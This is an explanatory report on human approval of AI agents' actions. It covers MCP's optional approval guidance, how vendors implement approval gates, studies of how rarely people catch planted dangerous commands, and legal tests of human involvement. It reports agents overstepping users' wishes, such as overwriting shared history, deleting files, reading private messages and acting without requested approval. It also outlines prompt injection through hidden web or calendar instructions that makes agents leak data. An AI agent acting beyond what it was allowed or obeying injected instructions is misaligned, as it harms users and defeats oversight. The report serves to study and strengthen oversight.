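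Even in the project's own example server, only one of 18 tools had annotations until May 2026, more than a year after the project introduced them. That month, the project accepted a contributor's change request, olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, which extended annotations to all 18.

### Why the protocol leaves the choice to developers

There are good reasons not to turn the SHOULD into a MUST. MCP governs messages between programs, and a server can't detect whether a person is watching at the other end. If the specification required human approval, a careless vendor could falsely claim to comply and no server could detect it, while a vendor that admitted its agent runs unattended would have to stop claiming conformance. The rule would then penalise candour, as the market for nominal gates does, and buyers would have no way to check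 a claim that a product is "MCP-compliant".

Users also need different things. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than exist today. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has much more reason to trust them than a person has to trust an unknown server installed from the internet. A compulsory prompt for every call would suit few of these users and could weaken control by adding to approval fatigue.

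The danger of a tool call often depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page and get such an agent to leak the data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. They conclude that the risk depends on the session as a whole. Only the application has access to the whole session, so it is better placed than the protocol to decide when to ask for approval.

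An example from Trofimov and Novikov supports a similar point but involves no attacker. An agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. If a rule had required approval for each call, the user would have seen two reasonable-looking prompts and might well have accepted both. A single prompt for the whole trip would have been more useful, but a protocol that prescribed one prompt per call might have discouraged a developer from designing it.

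Mistakes in a standard are also slow to correct. Under a policy adopted in 2026, a feature the project wants to remove must stay for at least twelve months, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. A badly designed compulsory prompt would therefore remain in use long after users had learned to click through it. MCP's designers have generally preferred to standardise little. *DADL* (2026), a paper on describing tools to agents, calls the protocol "intentionally minimal" because it leaves matters such as authentication to each server. Standardising little probably makes the protocol easier to adopt. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the registry in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 less than six weeks later.

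These arguments are convincing against a single compulsory interface, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving "human in the loop" undefined, since a standard can define a feature without requiring it. MCP already does this elsewhere. A server doesn't have to offer tools, but one that does MUST declare them. Authorisation is also optional, as IntuitionLabs notes, with further rules for products that support it. The specification could likewise let a client run without approvals but require any client that advertises an approval gate to hold the call until a person answers.

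Such a rule is easier to enforce. An ordinary server can't detect whether a person approved a call, but a tester who has the client can connect it to a dummy server and check whether the delete message arrives before anyone has clicked. The project has begun to move in this direction for other features. The Model Context Protocol's list of final proposals includes one that requires conformance tests before a new technical feature becomes final, and another that sets security requirements for clients when they install local servers. The dummy-server test would cover only the gate, and each workplace would still have to check whether the person reads the prompt.

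### What this costs a buyer

Suppose three clients are connected to the same database server, whose developer has wrongly marked the delete tool as read-only. The first client requests approval for every call, so the manager has a chance to catch the deletion. The second treats every installed server as trusted and skips approval for tools marked read-only, so the 4,000 records are deleted. The third never requests approval. All three vendors can describe their products as MCP-compliant, and the second can truthfully add that its client requests human approval before actions that the tool labels identify as destructive.

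A company that sells only a server has even less basis for promising human control. It can recommend that customers use a client with approval prompts, and since July 2026 it can more easily send the user a question, but the customer's client controls what the user sees. "Human-in-the-loop" on a server vendor's web page may therefore describe another company's product. A buyer has to ask which clients the claim covers and what happens in the others.

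Access rights raise the same problem. In a May 2026 information sheet cited by IntuitionLabs, the US National Security Agency noted that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start of a connection, so two organisations can both claim compliance while enforcing different rules about who may do what. Maxim Zavodchik, a researcher at the security company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that under the new version critical security boundaries are "entirely dependent on how developers implement them".

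A large company can test its client. It can also buy a gateway, a separate product that checks calls on their way to the server, and set its own approval rules there. A small company is more likely to assume that a product has a human in the loop after reading that it follows an open standard in which there should always be one.

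## Approval features in agent products: one word, several mechanisms

MCP leaves approval to the companies that build clients, gateways and servers, and they use the word for quite different features. One way to compare these is to give each product the same job. Suppose an agent asks to send one email to a customer and then, over the next few minutes, asks to send 50 more, each with its own recipient and text. The email tool sends one message per call. The useful measure is how many of the 51 emails a person could have read before they were sent, whether or not anyone did.

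### From 51 reviews to one

The Spring AI Playground, an application for building and trying out agent tools, shows the user all 51 emails for approval. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes a single setting for each tool, REQUIRED or DISABLED. With REQUIRED, the software pauses every call and shows the tool's name and arguments, which here are the recipient and the text. The tool's author can reword the prompt, so a careless author could leave the arguments out. A user who takes 20 seconds over each email spends 17 minutes answering prompts.

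When an agent sends 51 emails through TrueFoundry's gateway, the administrator's settings determine whether a person reviews every email or only the first. The gateway holds the first email and notifies a designated approver, who sees the tool, the requester and the arguments. Under the "Once" setting, each later email needs a new approval. If the administrator has chosen a 30-minute window instead, the other 50 emails go out without anyone seeing them. Wang (2026) says in *The Human Gate*, an article on TrueFoundry's website, that such a window should not be described as "a fresh human review of every later argument set".

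Docker's gateway controls which tools an agent can use from inside a sandbox, and an administrator can write a rule that requires approval for every tool not labelled read-only. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, each matching call brings up a new prompt for the person operating the agent. The prompt identifies the server and gives the reason stated in the rule, such as "non-read-only tool call", but omits the call's raw arguments. An agent sending 51 emails would therefore trigger 51 prompts, and the user would approve each email without seeing its recipient or text unless the client displays them elsewhere.

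Cloudflare sells building blocks for agents, so the number depends on the developer who uses them. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes three:

- MCP elicitation is the protocol's own way for a server to question the user, so the email server's developer decides when to ask. An answer typically takes minutes.
- In a workflow approval, the developer of the application inserts a pause into a longer task. The pause can last for months or years.
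- In Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls tools, and the program stops whenever it reaches a method that the developer has marked as requiring approval.

A server's developer could request approval before every email or only before the first. A workflow pause before the whole batch would require one decision on 51 emails. That could be a good review if the screen listed all of them, but a poor one if it showed only "Send the campaign?" A Code Mode program that sent the emails one at a time would stop for approval 51 times.

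The developer also has to build the screen for workflow and Code Mode approvals. Cloudflare advises showing people all the arguments, but in its sample code for expense approvals, the amount is a placeholder of 0 that the developer has to replace.

### How long an approval lasts

Coding agents often let the user choose how long an approval lasts when the prompt appears. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, the user can approve a tool once or for the rest of the session. In GitHub's example, the agent asks to delete one file, and a user who picks the session option also approves every later use of the delete command in that session, including one that would delete everything in the folder. Microsoft's *Use tools in chat* lists the options for the VS Code editor, where an approval can cover the current session, the workspace or all future calls.

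Approvals for a session or for all future calls are standing approvals, like TrueFoundry's time window. A user who approves the email tool for a session has seen only one of the 51 emails. Approval for all future calls also covers any email the agent sends in later sessions.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how long an approval lasts depends on the kind of action. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, "don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits but permanently, within one project, for a shell command. The approval can also cover more than the command shown. In Anthropic's example, when the agent wants to run `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The prompt offers such an option only if it can show everything the option would allow. A saved rule that allows calls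 to an MCP tool names the tool but cannot limit its arguments, so a rule for the email tool would cover every recipient.

Some prompts in Claude Code also let the user switch to "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer, instead of the user, judges actions. OpenAI offers a similar option in its coding agent, Codex. The Codex reviewer checks for problems such as private data going to untrusted destinations. It might well catch an email that a tired person would have approved, but no person would see the emails it approved.

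Wang considers standing approvals useful when confirming again would add no judgement, as when an agent runs the same tests 50 times. Fifty different emails are a harder case, because approving one gives little reason to approve the next. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the survey of practitioners, likewise advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Whether users can revoke a standing approval also matters. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. A new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session still had them when the user reopened it.

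### Whether the approved email is the one that goes out

Binding means that the action carried out is exactly the one the person approved. Without it, an email can change between approval and sending, for example because the agent rewrites it.

Much like the safeguard in the UT Austin slides, Docker's gateway uses a digest to check whether anything has changed since the user confirmed the request, and denies the request if it has. According to Docker's *MCP policy reference*, the request includes a call's arguments whenever they are available in structured form, so the digest presumably covers the recipient and text. If it does, the user's approval is tied to details that Docker's prompt did not show.

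Code Mode gets a similar result by running the program again. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that when the program reaches the first email, the software records the call's method and arguments and stops the program. After approval, it restarts the program from the beginning. Completed calls return their recorded results, so no customer gets the same email twice. Each repeated call must have the same method and arguments as before, or the run ends with an error. A program that put the current time in each subject line would fail this check unless it recorded the time with a function Cloudflare provides.

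TrueFoundry ties each approval to the requester, server and tool, so an approval for one employee's agent doesn't carry over to another's. For single-use approvals, Wang writes that the decision is tied to the pending execution. But the client has to send the call again after the approval, and neither Wang nor TrueFoundry's documentation mentions comparing the new arguments with the ones the approver saw, so a buyer who needs a guarantee that they match should ask for one.

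### When nobody answers

In the Spring AI Playground's own chat, an approval prompt counts as refused if nobody answers within two minutes, the window is closed, or an error occurs. The software then tells the model that the user declined and that it should not try again. Docker denies a tool call if the client cannot show the prompt or the prompt fails.

TrueFoundry's gateway leaves the email unsent and returns a result marked "approval pending" so the agent can try again later. This marking is TrueFoundry's own convention, and Wang warns that a client that doesn't support it may not wait correctly. The email would still be held, but the agent might tell the user it had been sent. A refusal applies only to the current request, and the next attempt creates a new request. For a permanent block, TrueFoundry recommends disabling the tool or removing the user's access.

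With Cloudflare's workflows, the developer decides what happens when nobody responds to an approval request. One sample on its patterns page stops the task with an error after seven days without an answer, and another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24. The introductory sample also sets a seven-day limit, but then processes the expense without checking that an approval arrived. If a timeout returns no approval, as the later sample implies, a developer who copied the introductory sample would have a workflow that processes expenses even when nobody responds. An explicit refusal is safer, since Cloudflare's *Run Workflows* states that a refusal raises an error.

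Rejecting an action also doesn't undo the ones before it. If the user rejects the 20th email in Code Mode, the run ends, but 19 customers have already received theirs. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* describes a rollback feature, but it works only for methods whose developer has written a way to reverse them. A developer can do this for saving a note, but not for sending an email that someone has already read.

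### The mechanisms side by side

| | TrueFoundry gateway | Docker gateway | Cloudflare Code Mode | Anthropic's Claude Code, manual mode | Spring AI Community's Playground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A designated approver or an administrator | The person operating the agent | Anyone the developer's application allows | The user | The user |
| What the person sees | Tool, requester and arguments | Server and reason, without arguments | Method and arguments, if the developer displays them | The proposed action | Tool and arguments, by default |
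| Binding | Requester, server and tool | The evaluated request, checked by digest | Same program, method and arguments | The action shown, or a saved rule | The paused call |
| Duration | One use or a time window | One request | One call | One action, a session or permanent | One call |
| Timeout or error | The call does not run | The call is denied | The run stays paused until the developer's clean-up routine rejects it | A command the software cannot parse needs approval | Counts as a refusal |
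| Exempt | Tools outside the policy and traffic outside the gateway | Calls that a rule permits without approval, and users with no active policy | Methods the developer has not marked | Read-only commands and anything a saved rule allows | Tools set to DISABLED |
| Emails put to a person | 51 or 1 | 51, without their contents | 51 | 51 or 1 | 51 |

The exemptions can reduce the last row to zero. TrueFoundry lets an administrator require approval only for tools that their server labels as destructive. An email tool doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so an honest developer might label it non-destructive, and all 51 emails would then go out without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive and can also ask about tools that advertise other side effects.

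In Docker's rules, only the exact name `@requireApproval` triggers an approval step in the gateway. An administrator who wrote `@requireConsent` instead would get no approval step. Within its own software, Docker has in effect given "approval" the strict definition that the word lacks in advertising.

### Where the gate sits

A company could also write "Always ask me before you send an email" in the agent's instructions. The model will often comply, but it may overlook the instruction or treat an earlier message as permission. If it then proposes the call without asking, the software won't hold it for approval. By Baum and Laux's test, the person is not in the loop, because the email can go out without them. Instructions are useful because they affect what the model tries to do, but they don't change what the program allows. Anthropic tells its users that permission rules are "enforced by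 Claude Code, not by the model".

An approval gate in the client, such as Claude Code's, can use the whole conversation to explain a request, but it covers only that client. If the sales team connects a different application to the same email server, emails sent through that application are subject only to its own approval step, if it has one.

A gateway applies one set of rules to every client that connects through it, so an administrator doesn't have to rely on each employee's settings. It cannot control calls that take another route, as Wang points out, so the company has to make sure agents can reach the email tool only through the gateway. The gateway also receives less of the conversation, so its approver may not know why the agent is trying to write to this customer.

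An approval gate in the tool's own server covers every client that uses that server, but it relies on the client to report the answer, as does any question sent through MCP. Docker's gateway also relies on the client for this. Docker describes the gateway's approval feature as a confirmation step, not as approval by an administrator.

The Spring AI Playground has gates in two of these places. Its own chat shows a dialog, and calls from outside applications go through a gate in its server, which refuses them if the application cannot ask the user. The Playground can also put its server in front of another company's tool, because it cannot detect whether that company asks for approval. It doesn't ask again about calls its chat has already checked; otherwise, the user would have to answer 102 prompts for 51 emails.

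Who controls the gate's settings may matter as much as where the gate is placed. Claude Code users can normally switch to modes that reduce or skip prompts. But if an organisation has set one of its connected tools to "ask", Claude Code prompts on every call to that tool, even in those modes.

### What a buyer can learn from the product page

TrueFoundry, Cloudflare and the Spring AI Community all describe their features as "human-in-the-loop", but a buyer can't tell from that phrase whether a person sees 51 emails or one. The technical documentation explains how long approvals last, whether the prompt includes the arguments and, in most cases, what happens when nobody answers. The vendors are often frank about the limits, but a buyer has to know what to look for.

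Documentation cannot show how a particular customer has set the product up. Two companies can buy the same TrueFoundry gateway, and one may approve every email while the other approves one email every half hour. Documentation also cannot show how carefully the approvers read. The Spring AI Playground lowers the displayed risk of another company's tool by one level when the user turns approval on, whether or not the user then reads the prompts.

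A product may also behave differently from what its settings suggest. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not require one. Creating a draft is much less serious than sending an email, and Anthropic may have changed the feature since.

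In the same tests, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. A buyer could therefore have seen 51 prompts or none, depending on the mode. The buyer could check by having the agent send 51 harmless emails to the buyer's own address and counting the prompts.

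## Claude Code: how often people catch a dangerous request

Counting approval prompts shows how many actions a person could have stopped, but not how many bad ones they would stop. Measuring that requires putting a bad request in front of a reviewer and recording the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the results of such a test. It announced that new sessions of the company's coding agent would normally start with an automated reviewer instead of approval prompts.

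### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

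The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, the model behind Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the model allowed. The other numbers in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
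|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

How much a person adds to the automated reviewer depends on whose decision is final. If either can block a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone. That gain of 0.6 percentage points requires the person to answer every prompt.

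If the automated reviewer referred every command it would block to the person, who could overrule it, a command would be stopped only if both rejected it. That happened in 137 cases, or 13.0%. This figure is probably too low, because real users would probably take more care over a command that came with a warning. But a product that lets a tired user overrule the automated reviewer could lose much of the protection the reviewer offers.

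A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, compared with 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). Six refusals are too few to measure the difference precisely, but nothing in these figures suggests that people were good at spotting dangers the automated reviewer missed.

### Approval fatigue

The testers got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Amazon's Eric Brandwine described this decline. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

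Fatigue explains only part of the result, however, because testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. Rest breaks that prevented the decline would still leave most of these commands uncaught. The decline may also have causes other than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't state how the study chose when to plant the command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

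In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Planting a dangerous command is a better test of whether people review requests carefully, because the right answer is known.

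Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. It reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Unlike the testers, these users might not see a dangerous command before it runs.

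People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan gives them more information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies plans and before-and-after views of file changes as the most informative things an agent can show for approval. Most approval prompts in current products contain much less, typically a raw command on a single line.

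But the 39% isn't a catch rate, because the study planted no dangerous plans and a user may reject a safe plan that takes the wrong approach to the task. The study's result applies to prompts for single commands, so a product that asks people to approve plans or finished batches of work could do better or worse.

### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It was about to make the automated reviewer the default, and the same announcement promotes the feature as a way to get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but the company published the results itself.

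The sample is large enough that chance would normally move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The setting is a larger source of uncertainty. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose and knew less about what a command might destroy. A developer working on a live customer database would probably be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. To match the automated reviewer, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

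The automated reviewer's 89% also depends on which commands the study used, and Anthropic describes them only as clearly dangerous. In its March article, Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The reviewer probably has to judge whether the user agreed, which is harder than recognising danger, less often when a planted command is clearly dangerous.

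A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the August study. In March the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's employees, which suggests that it did not score well simply by blocking a lot.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is closer to real work, but users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest tasks, those sessions would contain more harm even if people reviewed as well as the automated reviewer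 did.

### What developers say and what they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third of them said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

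In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, which offers some support for the view that people look harder when it matters. But the testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command, so either people overrate their own vigilance or they are more vigilant about their own files. The survey cannot show which is true because it recorded only what people said they do.

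Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A seller might call a product "human-in-the-loop" because a developer reads the finished code, but reading that code wouldn't reveal that the agent had deleted a database.

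Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. These answers are also self-reported.

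In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

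Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient about everything. The typical size of the agents' changes hardly moved, so smaller, easier-to-check changes don't seem to explain the pattern either. Yu and colleagues think the best fit is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. Better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments, so the study doesn't show that experience made people careless.

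These reviewers still approved fewer than half of the changes at the end, far below the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. The comparison is rough, since a reviewer who only leaves comments counts as not approving. But it suggests that "human review" of a finished code change and "human approval" of a command are different activities, even when the same developer does both.

### What the prompt tells the reviewer

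People sometimes approve a bad action because they have stopped reading the prompts or because the prompt doesn't reveal what is wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found both problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these figures don't show how often approval fails overall.

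According to Zhong and colleagues, the underlying problem is that prompts show a command but not its effects. "Run `python3 setup.py`" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know that the script will erase a folder.

Sometimes even the exact effect looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

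In a test of four prompts, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of these requests. Adding the action's exact details reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. A prompt that arranged the same facts around the consequence, for instance by stating that an attachment came from raw invoice rows, reduced it to 24.2%. The last reduction could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large.

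With the better prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take nearly an hour. A vendor that wants people to use such prompts will therefore have to ask for approval less often.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough by itself to help them catch more dangerous requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action stopped 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached,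 to the participants. This group stopped only 53.9% of the seven, despite having fewer prompts to answer.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. A person might want a $12 insurance policy they had not asked for, and nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. But about a third of participants in both groups approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Participants reported a strong sense of control whichever design they used, so a vendor's survey showing that customers are satisfied would be poor evidence that they are stopping bad actions.

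| Study | Bad requests | What the person saw | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence prompt | 6 of 12 | Instructions, exact action, history and consequence | 75.8% |

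The studies used different people and different bad actions, so the table can't be used to rank the prompts. It does show that 13.6% is not an upper limit on how often people catch bad actions. But the higher rates probably overstate how well reviewers would do in ordinary use, because someone who sees a bad request every second or third time has more reason to keep checking than a developer who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

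### A working gate that stops very little

Claude Code's approval prompt worked as intended in the study, and the testers were free to refuse. A product could therefore fully meet a strict definition of "approval-gated" that covered only the software, even if its users approved 86% of dangerous commands. The testers also counted as "in the loop" under Baum and Laux's test.

The testers had a real chance to stop the command, and 143 of them did, so it would be unfair to call this a nominal confirmation. But that chance doesn't guarantee a good catch rate, which depends on the prompts, how many there are and who answers them. A seller can truthfully promise the chance but would have to measure the catch rate, perhaps with planted requests like the one in this study.

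The automated reviewer creates a different problem for the definition because the approver is another program. Anthropic describes it as "a substitute for a human approver", and the company's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, says the model "reviews actions instead of you". These descriptions are clear, but a less careful vendor could advertise the same design as "every risky action requires approval", which would be true even though many buyers would picture a person.

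According to Anthropic's March account, even the automated reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project folder or actions that only read files. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, by looking at the user's messages and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer way or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

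Part of the model's job is to decide whether the user has already agreed to an action, and it can infer that approval from a request typed an hour earlier. When it allows an action on that basis, the user is not in the loop for that action under Baum and Laux's definition, though a user who is watching and ready to interrupt may be on the loop.

A buyer therefore has to ask both how likely the product is to stop a dangerous action and whether a person made the decision, because the phrase "human approval" combines the two. The automated reviewer was far better at stopping dangerous actions. But whether a person decided may matter for the buyer's own accountability and, for some decisions, the law. If a person is required to decide, an automated reviewer doesn't meet that requirement, however good it is. Someone who clicks through every prompt may technically meet it while stopping almost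 nothing.

### Better support for people, or fewer decisions for them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should keep human overseers and design agents around what those people need. They think that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to people who supervise agents.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce more of it, which makes careless approval even easier. They present this loop as a risk and have not shown that it is happening.

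They propose remedies beyond a clearer prompt. A product could ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or show related changes together. An employer could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses one a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

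Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it works through a longer plan. They also respond to the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but argue that an interface cannot give a reviewer expertise or shorten the working day.

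The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports their claim that design matters. So does the low catch rate early in Anthropic's sessions, which suggests that rest without better information would achieve little. However, none of these studies tested the full set of remedies, and many of the remedies would make agents slower to use, which users may not welcome. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

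The case for automated review is strongest for those repetitive clicks. Fatigue doesn't affect a model after 50 prompts, and in Anthropic's study the model caught most of what people missed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it leaves 11% of the dangerous commands unblocked. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage no matter who approves the action.

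The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement and recommend automated checks for the rest. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses the automated reviewer for all his coding but switches back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

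They disagree about whether people will make the remaining decisions well. Someone who has seen hardly any prompts for weeks may be fresh and take the next one seriously, or may have lost the habit of checking and much of the knowledge it requires. We can't tell which from the August study, because it measured people who answered many routine prompts about code that wasn't theirs. Its 13.6% figure is good evidence against relying on such people, but much weaker evidence about an expert who knows the system well and rarely has to approve anything.

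Most users will now have the automated reviewer on by default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the new default took effect on 14 August for individual and team subscribers, and manual mode remains available. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the default would extend the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The company notes that its published data cover only Claude Code. People who use the other apps for email or travel may be more like Yan's participants, who stopped well over half of the unwanted actions when they had to approve each action. The model in that experiment flagged all seven unwanted actions, but it also flagged three of the 11 that the task required. For everyday work, an automated reviewer's advantage over a person could be much smaller than 89% against 13.6%, and the reviewer may interrupt legitimate tasks more often.

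## California, the United Kingdom and the European Union: legal tests of human involvement

A company that lets software make important decisions about people may owe those people extra legal duties. Lawmakers have therefore had to settle what a person must do for a decision to count as made by a human.

Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications for warehouse jobs. A program gives each applicant a score out of 100 and recommends whether to reject them. A clerk opens one application, sees a score of 41 and the word "reject", and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later. California, the UK and the EU have different tests for whether that click makes the decision a human one.

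### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote the state's rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The term covers technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisionmaking. A business "substantially replaces" human decisionmaking if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. As the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains, human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

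- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output, together with other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The list is closed, so a business can't make up for a missing condition with something else, such as an audit showing that its software is accurate. A clerk who understands the score and may overrule it, but looks at nothing else, doesn't count as human involvement. The list covers the reviewer's knowledge, information and authority, but not review time.

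The rules apply to "significant decisions" about financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. A business that uses ADMT for such a decision must notify people beforehand, let them opt out unless an exception applies, and explain on request how it used the technology. Businesses already using ADMT for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### How the drafts changed

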